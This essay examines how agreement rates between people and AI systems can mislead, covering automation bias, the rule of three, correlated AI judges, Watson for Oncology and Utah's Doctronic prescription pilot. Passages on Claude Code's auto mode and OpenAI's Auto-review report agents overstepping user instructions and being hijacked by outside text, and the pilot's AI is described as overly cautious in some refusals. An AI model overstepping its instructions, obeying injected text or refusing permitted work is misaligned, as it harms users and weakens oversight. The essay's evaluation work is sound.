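In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias by overall agreement, which is how often people agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right. They asked 48 people without specialist training to grant or deny parole, and scored the decisions against records of who later re-offended. Each person made 16 decisions with a simulated AI recommendation and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. People agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305).

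By design, the AI was right in half the cases, so people who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. The 58.9% agreement rate suggests that it had some influence, but agreement alone can't show whether the influence helped. The rate would be about 59% if people accepted every right recommendation and 18% of the wrong ones, but also if they accepted every wrong recommendation and 18% of the right ones.

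Daish and colleagues also report accuracy, which is enough to separate the two. With two possible decisions and an AI that is right half the time:

acceptance of right advice = agreement + accuracy − 0.5

acceptance of wrong advice = agreement − accuracy + 0.5

| | Agreement | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the chart | 58.9% | 59.4% | 68% | 49% |
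| With the chart | 56.6% | 59.8% | 66% | 47% |

People working without the AI were right 60.2% of the time, so their own mistakes would have matched about 40% of the wrong recommendations. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement with the wrong ones to 49%, which is a sign of over-reliance, and the chart barely changed that figure. The chart gave people no way to spot wrong recommendations, because Daish and colleagues had generated its contents at random and balanced them across right and wrong advice. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether an informative explanation would reduce over-reliance.

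### When people reject good advice

A high rejection rate doesn't prove that a system is bad. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode about 53% of these warnings. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged about half appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for recommendations about patients' kidney function.

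A developer who counted every override as a software error would remove the kidney recommendations, which doctors mostly should have followed. An appropriate override doesn't show that the alert was false, because the two drugs may interact but the doctor may already have lowered the dose or arranged blood tests. To improve its alerts, a hospital has to review a sample of overrides for each type of alert, along with some alerts that doctors accepted.

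### What improves calibration

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. It counted seven with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, so the results may not apply to experienced doctors or bank staff.

The review lists "cognitive forcing" among the methods that helped. This means making people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. However, Guo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and others, who asked people to predict whether offenders would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were not clearly more accurate than those who saw it from the start. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest that committing to a first answer may be why their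 participants so rarely switched to correct advice. That reluctance leads to more mistakes if the system is usually more accurate than they are.

Explanations have a mixed record too. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the influential words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR fell only from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change that chance could explain. The gap between the rates of switching to right advice and to wrong advice grew from about 1.5 points to 8, so the highlights may have helped people tell right advice from wrong slightly better. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, so people followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

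A gain in overall performance can hide this effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, and the study found no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. The gain probably came from people following the AI more often in general.

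The evidence for feedback is stronger. Jones and colleagues had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two assistants were about equally persuasive in the statistical analysis. People in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, so participants had little chance of noticing the assistant's errors themselves.

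Many jobs don't provide this kind of feedback. A triage nurse may never learn what happened to a caller who stayed at home. A hospital could train its nurses on old cases with known outcomes and tell them after each one whether the software was right.

Raees and Papangelis list showing an AI's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect, although the bank's staff would have gained several points by using the system's confidence. Guo and colleagues found in an older hotel-review experiment that telling people the AI's overall accuracy reduced discrimination loss more than a heatmap of influential words did. But the AI in that experiment was so much better than the people that always following it was close to the best strategy, so the result is only weak evidence about whether such information helps people decide when to follow the AI.

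### Combining judgements without showing advice

Organisations can also combine human and AI judgements without asking people to decide when to take advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second person judges it without AI advice and breaks the tie. The coding of the 1970 censuses worked the same way, except that people made both of the initial judgements.

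Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In the pooled data, it was more accurate by 4.45 points.

The advantage came from how the two methods settled disagreements. People who saw advice that contradicted their first answer adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and rejected its answer 47% of the time when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, using tiebreakers gained more correct answers than it lost.

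The same figures are a reason for caution where AI errors are dangerous, because when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw its advice. A hospital that mainly wants its staff to catch the software's mistakes might reasonably prefer to show staff the advice, even if they make more mistakes overall.

The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In the comparison, people with advice had no second opinion, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. Real tiebreakers might behave differently from the simulated ones, because they would know that every case they saw was disputed. The second person also has to be good at the task. When Berger and colleagues tested the procedure against AI advice with explanations, the procedure did worse in three of 16 comparisons, all from a hotel-review task in which people did barely better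 than guessing.

At the bank, a second clerk would judge the 200 disputed payments. The procedure would beat the software alone only if that clerk were right about more than 120 of them. As in the censuses, it would miss the shared mistakes, which number 100 here.

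## Estimating the risk of rare, serious errors from agreement

An unnecessary trip to hospital and a missed heart attack each lower an agreement rate by the same amount. If one caller in 200 has a life-threatening emergency, triage software can match doctors on 99% of callers and still miss every emergency. Measuring agreement separately for emergencies and other calls would reveal this, but only if the sample contains enough emergencies.

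### Weighting disagreements by severity

A researcher can weight each kind of mistake by the harm it does. Suppose two triage programs advise the same 10,000 callers, and doctors judge every caller correctly.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the doctors | 99% | 97% |
| Callers sent to hospital unnecessarily | 90 | 298 |
| Callers with emergencies told to wait | 10 | 2 |
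| Harm score, counting a missed emergency as 100 unnecessary trips | 1,090 | 498 |

Program A has the higher agreement rate but does more than twice as much harm. The weight of 100 is a value judgement that a hospital might struggle to agree on, but the hospital doesn't need an exact figure. The two programs do equal harm when 90 + 10w = 298 + 2w, which gives a weight w of 26, so Program B is better if missing an emergency is more than 26 times as bad as wasting a trip.

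Vets who monitor cattle diseases use a similar calculation. In a review of methods for showing that cattle are free from an infection, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) call it the expected cost of error and note that the cost of an undetected outbreak is hard to predict.

When Anthropic compared manual approval in Claude Code with its automated check, it had a model grade harm from 0 (fully reversible) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the check. These figures are more informative than an approval rate, but they don't give the risk per session, because Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind of session. If it flagged manual sessions less than 38% as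 often as the others, serious harm would be rarer in manual sessions overall.

Severity scores also depend on very few cases. Program B missed two emergencies, but in another sample it could easily have missed none or five. If it had missed none, its harm score would have included nothing for the worst kind of error, even though the program could still make one.

### The rule of three

Surgeons had this problem when keyhole surgery became popular and some reported a series of operations without any deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if something hasn't happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

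If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

A study of 250 cases with no serious errors therefore puts the upper bound on the serious error rate at 1.2%, or about 1 in 83 decisions. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no serious errors. If one turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 cases.

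The bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. For comparing options, Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest an estimate of 0.4/n, which would be 0.16% after 250 clean cases. In their example, a hospital with a preventable death rate of 1 in 100 changes how it manages sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they read as a reduction in risk. But even if the change had done nothing, there would be no preventable deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time. The estimate may be useful for planning, but it is hardly evidence that the change works.

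Another option is to combine the clean cases with what people already know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for this, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when someone uses them in later calculations. A small update to software with a long safety record deserves more confidence than an unfamiliar product with the same 250 clean cases. But a developer who starts out confident enough needs hardly any data to conclude that a product is safe, so readers should be able to see how much of the conclusion came from the starting assumption.

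### Raters who miss errors

The rule of three assumes that raters notice every error. If they notice only a share c, the chance that a case contains an error they notice is pc rather than p. Putting pc into the same equation gives:

p ≈ 3 / (nc)

Vets use this adjustment because a blood test can miss an infected cow. In the formula Meletis and colleagues describe, the test's sensitivity replaces c.

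In the seeded-error study of 1,053 testers, c was 0.136. If raters like these found nothing wrong in 250 cases, the bound would be 8.8% instead of 1.2%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, they would have to review about 221,000 cases without noticing an error. At 30 seconds a case, this would take one person roughly a year of full-time work.

The right value of c can be very different for other people and tasks. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* estimated the share of true adverse events (harms from medical care) that each of 30 reviewers would recognise. The average was 65%, with a range from 5.6% to 93.1%. After a thousand clean cases, the bound would be 0.3% for the best reviewer and 5.4% for the worst.

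scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which people approved or denied an AI agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But around a third of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. Anyone who used the game's figure for ordinary work would conclude that about 45,000 clean cases were enough, when the testers' figure calls for 221,000.

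Raters' confidence can't replace measuring c. Dissanayake and colleagues found that 36 people overseeing AI agents were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied substantially. The people who checked greenhouse-gas figures caught most typing mistakes but missed most breaches of the accounting rules, so even a carefully measured average of c can be badly wrong for the errors that matter. A researcher should plant serious errors of each important kind and calculate a separate bound for each kind.

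Drug safety studies have the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) says that studies that look for side effects actively or with a checklist report substantially more of them than studies that rely on patients to mention them. Similarly, a report of "no serious errors" in automated decisions means little unless it also states how thoroughly reviewers looked for errors.

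### Random and independent cases

Both formulas assume that the cases are a random sample of the decisions the system will make. A system that showed no serious errors with ordinary users during a week in June could still make them during a winter flu epidemic or when someone tries to trick it. The bound also applies only to the version tested, since an update can introduce new errors.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose 250 commands come from 25 sessions, and a misunderstanding at the start of a session would make all ten of its commands dangerous. The researcher then has only 25 independent pieces of evidence, so the bound is 12%. Infections in cattle also cluster, and Meletis and colleagues describe how later methods accounted for animals living together in herds.

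Surveillance programmes also save work by testing the animals most likely to be infected. A triage service could do the same with the 5% of callers who have alarming symptoms. If 1,500 randomly chosen callers from that group produce no serious errors, and raters notice every error, the upper bound on the group's error rate is 0.2%. Since the group is 5% of callers, its errors affect at most 0.01% of all callers. Reaching that figure with a sample of all callers would take 30,000 cases. The figure holds for the whole service only if serious errors are negligible among the other 95%, so the service should sample some of them as well.

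### How much one approval tells us

A clean study gives evidence about a system's overall error rate, but an organisation may also want to know how much a person's approval of a particular action should raise its confidence that the action is safe. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance that a person approves a safe action divided by the chance that they approve a dangerous one.

Suppose people approve 97% of safe actions and 86.4% of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.97 / 0.864, or about 1.12. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a million actions include 1,000 dangerous ones, of which people approve 864, and 999,000 safe ones, of which they approve 969,030. Of the 969,894 approved actions, 864 are dangerous, or about 0.89 in 1,000. An approved action is therefore only about a tenth less likely to be dangerous than an action nobody has reviewed.

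These rates are only illustrative, because the first comes from Claude Code users at work and the second from Anthropic's paid testers. A more careful reviewer who approved 97% of safe actions and 10% of dangerous ones would have a likelihood ratio of 9.7, and their approval would lower the chance that an action is dangerous to about 0.1 in 1,000. Someone who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so their approval doesn't change that chance.

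A rejection is more informative in the first example. People reject 13.6% of dangerous actions and 3% of safe ones, so a rejection raises the probability that an action is dangerous from 1 to about 4.5 in 1,000. Even then, more than 99% of the rejected actions are safe, which helps explain why users find such prompts annoying.

### Several approvals

If two people's errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two of the hurried reviewers would give a ratio of 1.12 × 1.12, or about 1.26, and it would take about 20 of them to reduce the danger tenfold. Two of the careful reviewers would give a ratio of 94.

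Independence here means that when an action is dangerous, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. If both careful reviewers overlook the same 10% of dangerous actions, the second approval adds no evidence that an action is safe, and the ratio stays at about 9.7.

Hospitals often ask a second nurse to check a dose of medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on this practice, cites observations by Westbrook and others in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% of these checks were fully independent. In most of the rest, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards.

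Two people can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same machine. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation, and as likely to miss a problem it failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

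The same caution applies when a person approves what an automated check has already passed. The testers in Anthropic's study rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those that it allowed. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. If the check ran first, the likelihood ratio of a tester's approval would fall from 1.12 to about 1.02, because testers also tended to miss the dangerous commands that the check allowed.

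Adding more AI reviewers has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

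The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those "errors" may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about. But the models' errors were also correlated on the easier items, and choosing models from different developers barely helped.

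Adding a different kind of AI may not provide independent judgments. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically for making decisions. People's answers were more independent in Kohli's study, where ten answers drawn from the human pool were equivalent to about four to six independent votes. Ten answers from colleagues with the same training might be equivalent to fewer.

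Researchers can sometimes detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept a claim and both accept its opposite, they must both be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses these contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The method can't detect mistakes that the models make consistently, so finding no contradictions doesn't establish that their errors are independent.

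### Ordinary traffic and dangerous cases

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires one rate from safe actions and another from dangerous ones, but ordinary use provides very little evidence about the second. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous. If an automated reviewer went from blocking 90% of those requests to blocking none, its approval rate on ordinary traffic would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

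Auto-review is an AI agent that approves or denies requests by OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to act outside a restricted area of the computer. The company's report on Auto-review, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026), lists the two kinds of evidence under separate headings.

| Heading | What OpenAI measured | Result |
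|---|---|---|
| Usability | Requests approved in ordinary internal use | 99.1% |
| Usability | All actions that went ahead, including those that needed no review | 99.93% |
| Safety | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, denied | 90.3% |
| Safety | Artificial cases of outside text hijacking the agent, denied | 99.3% |
| Safety | A hard monitoring test, dangerous sequences caught | 96.1% |

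The 99.1% shows that Auto-review seldom interrupts people. OpenAI calculated it on requests that users had approved, so if a user had approved something dangerous, Auto-review would have scored better by approving it too. The 99.93% is even less informative about the reviewer, because about 93% of the actions in OpenAI's example never reached it. Trębacz and colleagues say they built artificial cases for the safety tests because internal traffic contains too few of the possible dangerous scenarios.

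The safety results depend on which cases the developer includes. The 99.3% figure covers three categories of hijacking. It falls to 90.2% across all the categories OpenAI tested. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block. That may be right, but readers can't check this judgement about severity from the totals.

Real dangerous cases can be harder to catch than artificial ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It could be higher still, because the 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had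 flagged it later, which leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

If the 0.4% and 17% figures are accurate, the check approved 99.6% of ordinary actions and 17% of dangerous ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5.9. Its approval would then reduce the probability that an action is dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.17 in 1,000. If the true miss rate were 30%, the probability after approval would be about 0.30 in 1,000, but the approval rate on ordinary traffic would be almost the same.

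## Using agreement to approve a system or its decisions

Hospitals, state governments and police laboratories have all used agreement between people and computers to approve systems or their decisions. In the cases below, the agreement rates were high and the people judging were well qualified, but the design of the comparison often mattered more.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, software that used a cancer patient's details to sort possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Oncologists at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, compared its lists with the decisions of their tumour board, a group of 12 to 15 specialists who meet weekly to review cases. The comparison covered 638 breast cancers that the board considered between 2014 and 2016.

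Hagen (2016), in *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*, described the study as double-blinded, so the result was closer to independent agreement than to endorsement. Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* covered the first presentation of the results and reported agreement of 90% in the main analysis and 73% in a separate retrospective one. The study's 2018 paper reported 93%, which Coiera (2018) called impressive in *Journal Review*, a critical reading of the study.

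The second review explains most of the gap between 73% and 93%. Watson produced its advice in 2016, when some drugs and guidelines were newer than the board's original decisions, so the researchers sent the cases where the two disagreed back to the board for another blinded review. This was a sensible way to avoid counting more up-to-date advice against Watson, and the blinding prevented the board from simply adopting Watson's answer.

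But the board reconsidered only the disagreements, and its second review turned about 128 of the roughly 172 into matches. New drugs could also have changed its mind about the other 466 or so cases. If a tenth of those had stopped matching, the final rate would have been 86%. Reviewing only the disagreements is close to the discrepant resolution that the FDA advises against, although here the researchers had a better reason for it.

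The definition of a match was also generous, because the board's treatment counted if Watson had put it under either "recommended" or "for consideration". A longer list was therefore easier to match. A hospital can't learn from the 93% agreement rate whether Watson's first choice is any good.

Agreement was also lowest in cases where a doctor might most want advice. HMP Global Learning Network reported 80% agreement for cancers that had not spread, 45% for those that had, and 35% for cancers without high levels of a protein called HER2. It printed these figures beside an overall rate of 90%, but two groups with 80% and 45% agreement cannot average 90%. The figures are consistent with the 73% analysis, and Healthcare IT News attributed the figure of nearly 80% to that analysis. The researchers said they had expected lower agreement on complicated cases because doctors disagree more with each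 other about them. They may be right, but they would have needed a second tumour board to check.

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had trained Watson, so a high agreement rate at another hospital partly meant that its doctors practised as the New York doctors did. In 2017 the health news site STAT reported that a Danish hospital had dropped the software after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. STAT also found that IBM had published no study of the software's effect on patients. In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and attributed them to training on a small number of invented cases. In one example, a man was bleeding severely and Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

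IBM replied that it had kept improving the software in response to feedback from hospitals, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the bleeding patient was a test case, not a real person. Both points are fair, since testing is meant to find bad advice and no public evidence shows that Watson's advice harmed a patient. IBM later withdrew the product, and in 2022 sold much of its health-data business to an investment firm. This doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because products fail for many reasons. But after years of concordance studies, hospitals still had little evidence about whether patients did better with Watson than without it.

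### Doctronic's 99.2%

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company whose chatbot gives medical advice and refers users to its doctors. In its application, Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans had "aligned" with those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases.

The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), a study by Doctronic's own research group. It covered 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from one week in March 2025. Each patient first chatted with the AI, which wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. The clinicians had received the AI's note before the visit and could use it, so the two notes were not independent.

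OpenAI's GPT-4, not a doctor, judged whether the plans matched. Its instructions were to check that they were consistent and safe, allowing for minor differences, and it found 496 of the 500 pairs (99.2%) compatible. The other results suggest this standard was lenient. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 405 cases, so GPT-4 accepted the plans as compatible in at least 91 cases where the leading diagnoses differed. GPT-4 also rated how similarly a clinician would interpret the two notes, and the average was 6.1 out of 10. In the urgent-care study by Zeltzer and colleagues, K Health's software matched doctors in 56.8% of visits, but under a much stricter definition, so these percentages can't be used to rank the two products.

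One physician then reviewed 97 pairs of notes with different diagnoses (the count of matches implies 95 such pairs). The physician preferred the AI's note in 35, preferred the clinician's in 9, decided that the diagnoses were really the same in 36 and could not choose in 17. The physician did not review the 405 matches, where both notes could have been wrong. Hayat and colleagues had planned to hide which note the AI wrote, but the physician recognized its style within a few pairs. The evaluators of MYCIN did not know that a computer was among the prescribers.

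The study also tested a different task from the Utah system's. The most common conditions in it were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, whereas the Utah system decides whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure tablet or an antidepressant. Good results on flu are some reason to let a company try prescription renewals under supervision, but they are weak evidence that the AI would detect that a patient on a blood thinner has had a fall.

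### Utah's rule for the first renewals

Doctronic's system can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system checks a national prescription database and refers complicated cases to a doctor.

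The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What a licensed physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

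Press accounts differ from the contract on the first threshold. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Under the contract, 250 patients spread over 190 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug. Common drugs would get a reasonable check, but the doctors might never see a renewal of flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can itself cause dangerous ones.

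Even if the system made no serious errors with 250 patients and the reviewers missed nothing, the rule of three would only put the rate below 1.2%. Suppose that in Phase Three the system renews 10,000 prescriptions in a month and makes ten serious errors. A 5% random sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them about 35% of the time. Random sampling at these rates can track ordinary quality, but the state would need another way to find rare, serious errors.

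The contract requires Doctronic to report agreement separately for renewals the AI approves and those it refuses, so easy cases in one group can't hide problems in the other. Doctronic also has to report complaints and any harm it learns about. But the contract lists "physician concordance rate" as a benchmark without giving a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell in advance what result would keep the system in Phase One.

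### What the pilot has found

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28%, and physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and called the rest overly cautious.

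For every 1,000 requests, that is roughly:

| | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI did not recommend renewal | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The overall agreement rate is therefore about 85%. The 87 cases of excessive caution made patients wait, and some may have gone without their medicine in the meantime. The 65 cases in the top row are more worrying, because in Phase Three most renewals like them would go straight to the pharmacy.

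In those cases, the first physician wanted more information before approving the renewal, and a second physician then reviewed the request. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raised the rate from 91% to 97%. As at Manipal, only the disagreements were reviewed again, so the rate could not fall. Requiring both physicians to accept each renewal could not have produced a rate above 91%.

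In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers in the early data agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This would be a useful benchmark if two physicians had independently judged a random sample of requests. If the figure for agreement between reviewers comes from second reviews of disputed cases, however, it covers the hardest requests, while the figure for agreement with the AI covers an ordinary mix.

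The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so they and the AI would both miss a recent kidney test that the patient forgot to mention. Access to patients' medical records would reduce this problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require such access for the pilot. The later slides list better record requirements, an independent evaluation and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

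The evidence about harm is limited but reassuring so far. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on it, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had graded the disagreements with its physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, which the state thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

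Seven months in, the pilot was still in Phase One. In July the company had expected to move to fully automated refills soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah's wider programme grew in the meantime. In October, Stevens reported that new projects would cover acne care and physical therapy after childbirth as well as prescriptions (2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Later that week, Bruce described pilots by Doctronic and three other companies, and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had decided to join (2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

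### The argument over staged approval

The case for a staged approach starts with how prescriptions are renewed now. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and patients who can't get an appointment may stop taking their tablets. Doctronic also points out in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The AI should therefore be compared with ordinary practice, including its delays and shortcuts, because a careful doctor with plenty of time would be too high a standard.

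Approving a system in stages also lets a regulator learn about it before many people are exposed to it. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful. The state can cancel the pilot agreement at any time and for any reason, which is much easier than withdrawing a licence.

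Doctors' organisations have objected to how the state approved the pilot and to the loss of physician oversight. In a letter, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that each refill needs a new clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the request.

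The state refused to suspend the pilot. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, and invited the board to examine the rates of agreement between the AI and physicians. This argument is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since physician review does protect patients in Phase One, though how much depends on how carefully the physicians read. It doesn't answer the objection to Phase Three, when most of that protection disappears.

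The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight. The state could test whether the AI is safe with less oversight by following patients for several months and comparing their hospital visits, drug reactions and missed doses with those of similar patients who renewed through a doctor. It could also insert invented patients with a clear reason to refuse, such as a new pregnancy in someone taking a drug that harms a fetus, and count how many the AI and the reviewing physicians each caught. The contract requires Doctronic to report harm it "becomes aware" of, but this is a weaker check than either test because a patient who collapses at home may never tell the company.

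Another problem arises when a developer changes a system to approve more cases. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians called it too cautious. That would probably help many patients. But the extra approvals would be borderline cases that the old version had refused, so its safety record would not cover them. At least those cases should go back to Phase One after such a change.

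If the pilot shows that the AI is as safe as ordinary practice and gets medicine to more people, then suspending it, as the board requested, would keep some people from getting medicine. The published agreement rates are not enough to tell whether the AI is that safe or improves access.

### Four examiners and the wrong man

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to other countries. The FBI used a computer to compare it with the prints of tens of millions of people, and the search returned 20 possible matches. The fourth belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

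An FBI examiner compared the prints and declared a match. A second examiner verified it, and a supervisor agreed. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. An independent examiner appointed by the court also declared a match. On the same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody. The government later apologised and paid him $2 million.

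The last three of the four examiners each knew that an earlier examiner had found a match. In a 2006 report on the case, the US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that this knowledge had undermined the verification. The four examiners' agreement would have been strong evidence if each had made the comparison without knowing what the others thought.

The inspector general also blamed the unusual similarity of the two prints, which was partly a result of the computer search. The computer looks for the closest print among those of tens of millions of people, so when the right person is not in the database, the best wrong candidate may be very close. A match is therefore weaker evidence against a suspect whom a computer selected for similarity than against one whom detectives found in another way. The same problem arises whenever a system searches a large set for plausible answers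 and a person then confirms one.

The examiners made the mistake worse by reasoning backwards from Mayfield's print. They found details in the blurred Spanish print that they would probably not have marked otherwise, and explained away the differences. They did not know at first that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The inspector general found that his background had not caused the original mistake, but that learning this later may have made the laboratory slower to reconsider it.

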